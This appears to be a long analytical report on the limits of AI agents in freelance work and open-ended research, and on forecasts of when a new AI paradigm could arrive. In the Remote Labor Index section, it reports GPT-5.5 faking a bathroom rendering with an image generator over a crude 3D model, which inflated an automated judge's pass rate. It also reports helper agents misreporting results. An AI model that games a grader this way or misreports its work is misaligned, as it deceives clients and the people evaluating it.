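The first agents failed in ways that a client would notice at once. One delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next, or handed in files that would not open. Across all the agents, 46% of the deliverables were poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only about 1.2% of the total value. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and simple interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when they had to look at a drawing or try out a game. Claude had similar trouble in Pokémon.

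The higher figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety. Fable 5's rate is more than six times the best rate from the previous October. But the three newest models also had more help: a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a critic that sent the work back until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The update has no results for older models under these conditions, so it again doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness.

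GPT-5.5 faked part of one project. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. An automated judge could miss this unless it opened the 3D model in the right program and inspected it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's judgments of earlier agents' work. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Karpathy described a similar weakness in the AI judges that companies have tried in reinforcement learning.

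How long a project took the professional did not predict whether an agent would fail at it, so METR's time horizons don't describe this kind of work. The agents still failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but finished others that would take a person hours.

Newer models score much higher on a different test of professional work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These scores are not comparable with those on the Remote Labor Index, because the exam's tasks have verifiable outcomes. Still, they suggest that Fable 5's 15.8% may no longer reflect what the best agents can do.

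People were still hiring freelancers in late 2026, partly to work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, reports that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work, and that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. These findings describe what clients wanted to buy, so they don't show what an agent could have done without the freelancer.

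### Open-ended research

Research is harder to test because there is no finished product to match. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) got around this by giving an agent the main research questions of two papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote them, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

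One question was how far developers can control the personas a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use, processors for experiments, and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed in advance expected the agents to get stuck on an error they could not fix, but this happened only once, because of a fault in the harness. Still, Kirgis and colleagues gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

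The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas. They tested them on small sets of examples, many artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after 5. In the other project, the agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

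The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated every complaint as equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

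This is the closest parallel to Claude's play in Pokémon. The agents had the relevant facts in text but kept following a plan that was not working. They also lost track of instructions. Both papers were longer than the conference allowed, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool it had been told to use. Yet Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, so whatever improvement in persistence and self-correction let Claude win the game was not enough for research.

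Unlike the early Pokémon players, the agents rarely fooled themselves about results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the mistake each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a paper look better.

Several features of the study limit what it can show:

- It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading.
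- Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge could have affected the design.
- The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed.
- No person tried to answer either question in six days, so nobody knows how a good researcher new to the topic would have done.

The harness does not seem to be the main explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when it used Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to attempt the question about changing data. It did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving little to test the best one properly.

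### Missing ability or slow adoption

One explanation for these results is that the models lack an experienced employee's unwritten knowledge of the job, ability to learn from corrections, and judgment about which problems are serious. An agent without these would need a person to supervise it, however well it writes code.

The other explanation is that the models are already capable and companies haven't yet adapted to them. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after the companies reorganised work and taught people new skills. If reviewers can read only so much code, a better programmer, human or AI, will only add to the code waiting for review. Maintainers may also reject an agent's work because nobody gave it the project's rules.

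Slow adoption explains much of what happened in software, where the company's output kept rising for months after developers started using AI, and review became the bottleneck. It explains much less of the other results. Freelance clients don't have to reorganise a review department, and the professional's brief and files were meant to contain everything the project required, but Fable 5 still failed at about five projects in six. In the research study, the agents did not make good use of the money, time and written criticism they had. A better harness might have made them use more of these, as critics did in Pokémon, but deciding which criticism matters is part of a researcher's job.

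An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a model with a capable newcomer. Both would join the same project and work on it for several months with the same documents, tools and reviewers. The model could keep notes, but its weights would stay fixed. Someone would record every correction and the reason for it. If both made similar mistakes at first and needed fewer corrections over time, the main problem would be missing context, which an organisation can supply. If the newcomer soon needed little help while the model kept needing the same corrections, that would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability to learn or to judge.

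None of these studies made that comparison. METR's comparison of outside contractors with its own maintainers shows that people also do worse when they lack context, but it did not measure how fast the contractors caught up. He and colleagues followed the same developers for more than two years, but the models changed during that time. METR's maintainers gave reasons for rejecting code, and letting the agents revise the code in response would be a simple first step. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Better results would show that the models had improved, but without a human newcomer working to the same deadline, they would not show how much of the original failure was due to the models rather than the difficulty of the task.

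## How soon a new paradigm could arrive

If today's agents lack an ability AGI requires, and neither scale nor ordinary engineering will supply it, AGI is far off only if the missing method is far off too. This third premise of the argument from Pokémon is hard to test because progress can't be measured on an idea no one has had yet. Forecasters have looked instead at how often AI researchers have had ideas this large, and how long those ideas took to become working systems.

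### An estimate from past advances

Scott Alexander made a simple estimate of this kind on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. He applied it to the time since the last advance of a given size.

Suppose that T years have passed since that advance, and that we know nothing else about when the next one will come. We could be at any point in the gap, so the fraction of it that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the next advance is t years away, the fraction is T/(T + t). The wait is longer than t whenever the true fraction is smaller than this, which has a probability of

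P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

Setting this to one half gives t = T, so the median wait equals the time already passed. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within a third of that time. Alexander calculated these two figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the rest of the table comes from the same formula.

| An advance as large as | Years since (T) | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within | Chance by 2030 |
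|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 20% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 31% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 67% |

Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs another advance as large as the transformer or deep learning should see a 25% chance of it arriving within three to five years. People who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI predict about the same wait. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years, until after 2053. The argument is a good reason not to be confident that the wait will be long, but it doesn't justify confidence that the advance will come soon.

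AGI might also need two such changes, perhaps one for learning on the job and another for originating ideas. If advances arrive at random at a steady but unknown rate, and the formula is right about the next one, the chance of getting two within t years is the square of the chance of getting one:

P(two within t) = (t/(T + t))²

The chance of two advances as large as the transformer by 2030 is 9%, compared with 31% for one. The median wait for two is about 22 years, compared with 9 years for one. It would be about 28 years if the search for the second could start only after the first was found, and the length of one search was unrelated to the length of the other. For two changes as large as reasoning models, the median wait would be about five years.

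### Problems with the estimate

The answer depends heavily on which advances count. LeCun uses a shorter list than Alexander. According to *From language models to world models*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, he told Le Monde in January 2026 that AI had been through two revolutions, deep learning twelve years earlier and chatbots three years earlier. The median wait for the next revolution is about three years if we count from chatbots and about seventy if we count from the invention of neural networks in the 1950s. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these starting points.

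The formula also has a poor record on Alexander's own list of advances. The list dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, to 1967. In 2009, 42 years later, the formula would have given a 2% chance of another advance as large within a year, but deep learning came in 2010. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance as large by 2026, but Alexander does not list one. The formula always gives a very short wait just after an advance, and the wait grows the longer nothing happens. The figures for reasoning models are short mainly because the last such advance was recent, so they are the least reliable in the table.

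More seriously, the formula estimates when any large advance will arrive, and that advance may not supply the ability AGI still needs. A new design could make image generation far better without helping an agent keep track of its goals. If only half of the advances as large as the transformer would supply the missing ability, the median wait for such an advance doubles to 18 years, and the chance of one by 2030 falls to 18%.

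Alexander answers a different objection, that the easy ideas are gone and the next one will be harder to find. He says fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has attracted them unusually fast. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. This is reasonable if the only worry is that ideas get harder to find, but the wait could be longer if the next few advances are of the wrong kind.

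Alexander also argues that, in the past, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue after an old method had stopped making good use of more compute. LLMs still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk a replacement. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had, and then progress to continue at the old rate. Current trends would then be a good guide to when AGI will arrive, even if LLMs never reach it. But this assumes that one of the existing proposals works.

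### From an idea to a working system

Turning a new paradigm into a working AGI would also take time. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invented a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model on the scale of a human brain.

Yarrow Bouchard took the opposite view in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025). Bouchard expects a paradigm beyond LLMs to arrive eventually, but thought it extremely unlikely that even one discovered soon could become a working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, but he disputed Bouchard's claim about seven years. He argued that LLMs existed in only a paper or two in 2018, and within seven years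 had 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind them and could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most people in 2018, he argued, would have called a forecast of this progress absurd.

Byrnes added that the next method should develop faster, because researchers now have far more compute, better software and many more experts. Another commenter, titotal, objected that much of this is tuned for current methods, and compared Byrnes's argument to expecting the engineering behind Google searches to have made LLMs arrive instantly. Byrnes replied that some of the earlier engineering did help. Around 2010 to 2015, programmers built tools for spreading work across many computers, and AI researchers later used them. Bouchard accepted this for general tools but doubted that software written for deep learning would help much with a different method.

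Bouchard's best reply was that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. If the people who expect LLMs to get there in another two to seven years are right, LLMs will have taken nine to fourteen years in total. If LLMs are a dead end, their history shows rapid progress, but not that a method can reach AGI in seven years. Byrnes answered that one example of rapid progress was enough to make Bouchard's claim that the next method was extremely unlikely to take less than seven years look overconfident. He said he didn't need to prove that it would be that fast. Without better evidence, he would start from about even odds.

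Bouchard then acknowledged that the claim rested on an intuition from watching AI progress, and offered some slower examples. Bouchard dates backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, to 1970, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, to 2011, 41 years later. LeCun said in 2024 that his own plan, published in 2022, would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI, which means at least twelve years from publication. Sutton published a plan also in 2022 and gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, though it is unclear whether he meant they would also have built it. Bouchard regards both as goals more than forecasts.

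Byrnes objected to counting from LeCun's 2022 paper because, three years later, hardly anybody was treating LeCun-style AGI as urgent. If people start to worry only once a method does something that LLMs can't, Byrnes guessed that they would have zero to two years left. Much of the disagreement about the delay is therefore about when to start counting, since an idea may spend decades in obscurity and then advance very quickly.

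The next table combines these delays with Alexander's formula. It assumes that AGI needs one more advance as large as the transformer, that any such advance would be enough, and that nobody had made one by May 2026.

| Delay from idea to AGI | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% | 68% |
| 2 years | 18% | 44% | 65% |
| 7 years | 0% | 18% | 57% |
| 12 years (LeCun's minimum) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

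The delay matters a great deal for AGI by 2035 but much less for AGI by 2045. The zeros also depend on the idea being new. If somebody has already published it but nobody has noticed, part of the delay may be over.

### Why a brain-like method might advance quickly

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why he expects the last stage to be so short. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from one learning method, repeated across about 100 million similar units in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, so the method can't be very complicated. With the same brain design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution prepared them for none of these. A person who practises with a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone having to run a research project first.

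Byrnes thinks LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities early but makes it hard for them to go beyond what people already know. In his view, a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would look useless for most of its development, and by the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would already have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes guesses that going from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that *AI 2027* allows for the same improvement in LLMs. He also thinks something like a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system to human level.

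A commenter on the post made several good objections. The first working version of a new method would probably be inefficient, so someone with a huge cluster of processors would get useful results from it more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Developers would also combine it with LLMs or have it imitate human data, so it would become useful earlier and improve more gradually. A simple idea can take years to develop. The commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet today's models took many years of research. Computers also took many years to go from average to superhuman play in chess and Go.

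The commenter's argument about the speed of the last stage is more convincing, because it is based on how several technologies developed, while Byrnes relies mainly on his own view of how the brain works. But even if Byrnes is right, AGI need not come soon, because the brain proves only that a better learning method exists, and somebody still has to find it. He notes that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations based on them have no modern practical use. In 2025 he put the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but stressed that nobody knows.

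If the last stage is as short as Byrnes thinks, however, a lack of impressive results from alternatives to LLMs is weak evidence about how far away AGI is, because their developers would have little to show until shortly before AGI arrived.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun's attempt to replace LLMs is one of the best funded. He left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bouchard had argued that unusual ideas about AI rarely get funding. That may be true for most researchers, but the best-known ones can now raise money for such ideas.

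AMI is building world models, which predict what will happen next in the world, including the effects of an agent's own actions. Its starting point is a design LeCun introduced in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A robot can use a model of this kind to plan as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the camera image into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
2. A predictor network takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the description of the next moment.
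3. The predictor takes its own output as input, and so looks several actions ahead.
4. The robot compares the predicted outcomes of different plans with a description of its goal, and carries out the plan that comes closest.

A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. AMI Labs (2026) argues that much of what sensors record is unpredictable, so its models learn descriptions that leave out such details. Leaving them out also makes planning faster. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from the same line of research, took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that generated pixels took about 4 minutes, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

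The results so far are real but modest. In December 2025 LeCun and some of the engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a model that answers questions about images. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it matched the best models of slightly larger size with little more than a third of the decoding operations, but adds that the match was no great feat in itself. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* described new papers from LeCun's circle as showing that current models were still brittle.

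Later work on robots has the same weakness. One version of *La-JEPA* (2026) learned 20 tasks from a robotics benchmark and succeeded on 95.2% of attempts under clean conditions, but on only 56.5% when the test conditions were randomised. The randomised result was still almost 20 percentage points better than that of a similar earlier model. Training it on all 50 of the benchmark's tasks lowered its randomised success on the original 20 to 49.9%. A general learner should not get worse at some tasks because its training included a wider variety of them.

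*RoboJEPA* (2026) is more encouraging for LeCun's approach because it reports the first scaling laws for world models trained on large amounts of data from several kinds of real robots. Developers can use such laws to predict how much better a larger model will perform, as they do with LLMs. If these laws hold, a company with spare compute could scale the method up quickly, as Alexander expects. But the largest predictor in the study has 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading LLMs.

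None of these results shows an agent pursuing a goal for days or learning a job, the abilities that Claude seemed to lack in Pokémon. AMI aims to build systems with persistent memory that can reason and plan, but LeCun has given no date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" and that, unlike a typical start-up, AMI could not release a product in three months, as Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports. AMI's work so far gives little reason to shorten LeCun's estimate of a decade or more.

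World models may not replace LLMs. Developers are already mixing the new approach with the old one, as the commenter on Byrnes's post predicted. World Labs, a rival company co-founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, released a world model in September 2026 that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a transformer whose performance improves with more training compute. One of the models that *La-JEPA* outperformed was built on Qwen2.5, a language model. If a mixture of the two approaches led to AGI, LeCun and his critics could both claim to have been right.

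### New methods in short-timeline forecasts

People who expect AGI soon often expect new methods too. In *AI 2027*, the best-known short-timeline scenario, a fictional company's models keep learning after release, and by early 2027 the company trains its latest model continuously on new data. It then develops two more methods, with copies of the model doing much of the research. One lets models store their thoughts as numbers instead of having to write them down as text. The other lets a model think for a long time about hard problems, trains a new model to reach the same answers faster, and repeats the process.

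The numerical memory would be a moderate change in the sense used here, and the repeated training would be a new training stage. The scenario agrees with sceptics that the methods of 2025 were not enough. It rejects the third premise because it expects companies to find what is missing within about two years.

Anthropic's leaders were similarly relaxed about continual learning. According to the publication Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Byrnes has noticed that researchers who focus on LLMs readily agree that algorithms might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. This makes their disagreement with researchers who expect a new paradigm look larger than it is.

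The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can add the missing abilities to an LLM. In his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire continual learning just by imitating people who have it. He leaves open whether it could come from software that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, which is the kind of solution the companies have in mind. If that works, AGI may need at most a moderate change.

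### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

In *AI 2027*, AIs doing research find the new methods, and Alexander also expects AI to shorten the wait once it contributes to research. If AI makes the whole search s times faster, the chance of waiting longer than t years in his formula becomes T/(T + st). For an advance as large as the transformer, doubling the speed would cut the median wait from nine years to four and a half and raise the chance of such an advance by 2030 from 31% to 47%. A tenfold speed-up would cut the median wait to less than a year.

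Speeding up the whole search tenfold is much harder than speeding up the programming tenfold. Suppose half of the time goes to writing code and running experiments, and the other half to deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the first half ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the search takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the search would go only twice as fast.

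In effect, Demski thinks the field mostly lacks time to test its ideas, while Benson-Tilsen thinks it mostly lacks the right ideas. AI could speed up the search for a new paradigm a lot if Demski is right, but not if Benson-Tilsen is.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 fit this division of labour, since they did the engineering well but judged ideas badly. So AI was probably already speeding up the engineering but had much less effect on the choice of what to investigate. For progress to keep accelerating, better models would also have to improve that choice enough to make up for the remaining ideas being harder to find.

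Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm only as research tools, like search engines and programming software. That is plausible for a brain-like method, which is held back because nobody understands how the cortex learns. It is less plausible for smaller changes. Reasoning models, for example, combined LLMs with reinforcement learning, both of which developers already had. Finding another such combination takes many experiments, and software can score the results, so agents are much better suited to it than to inventing a new theory of learning. AI is therefore most likely to speed up the search for a new training stage, which may come soon anyway, and would help least if AGI requires a replacement for LLMs.
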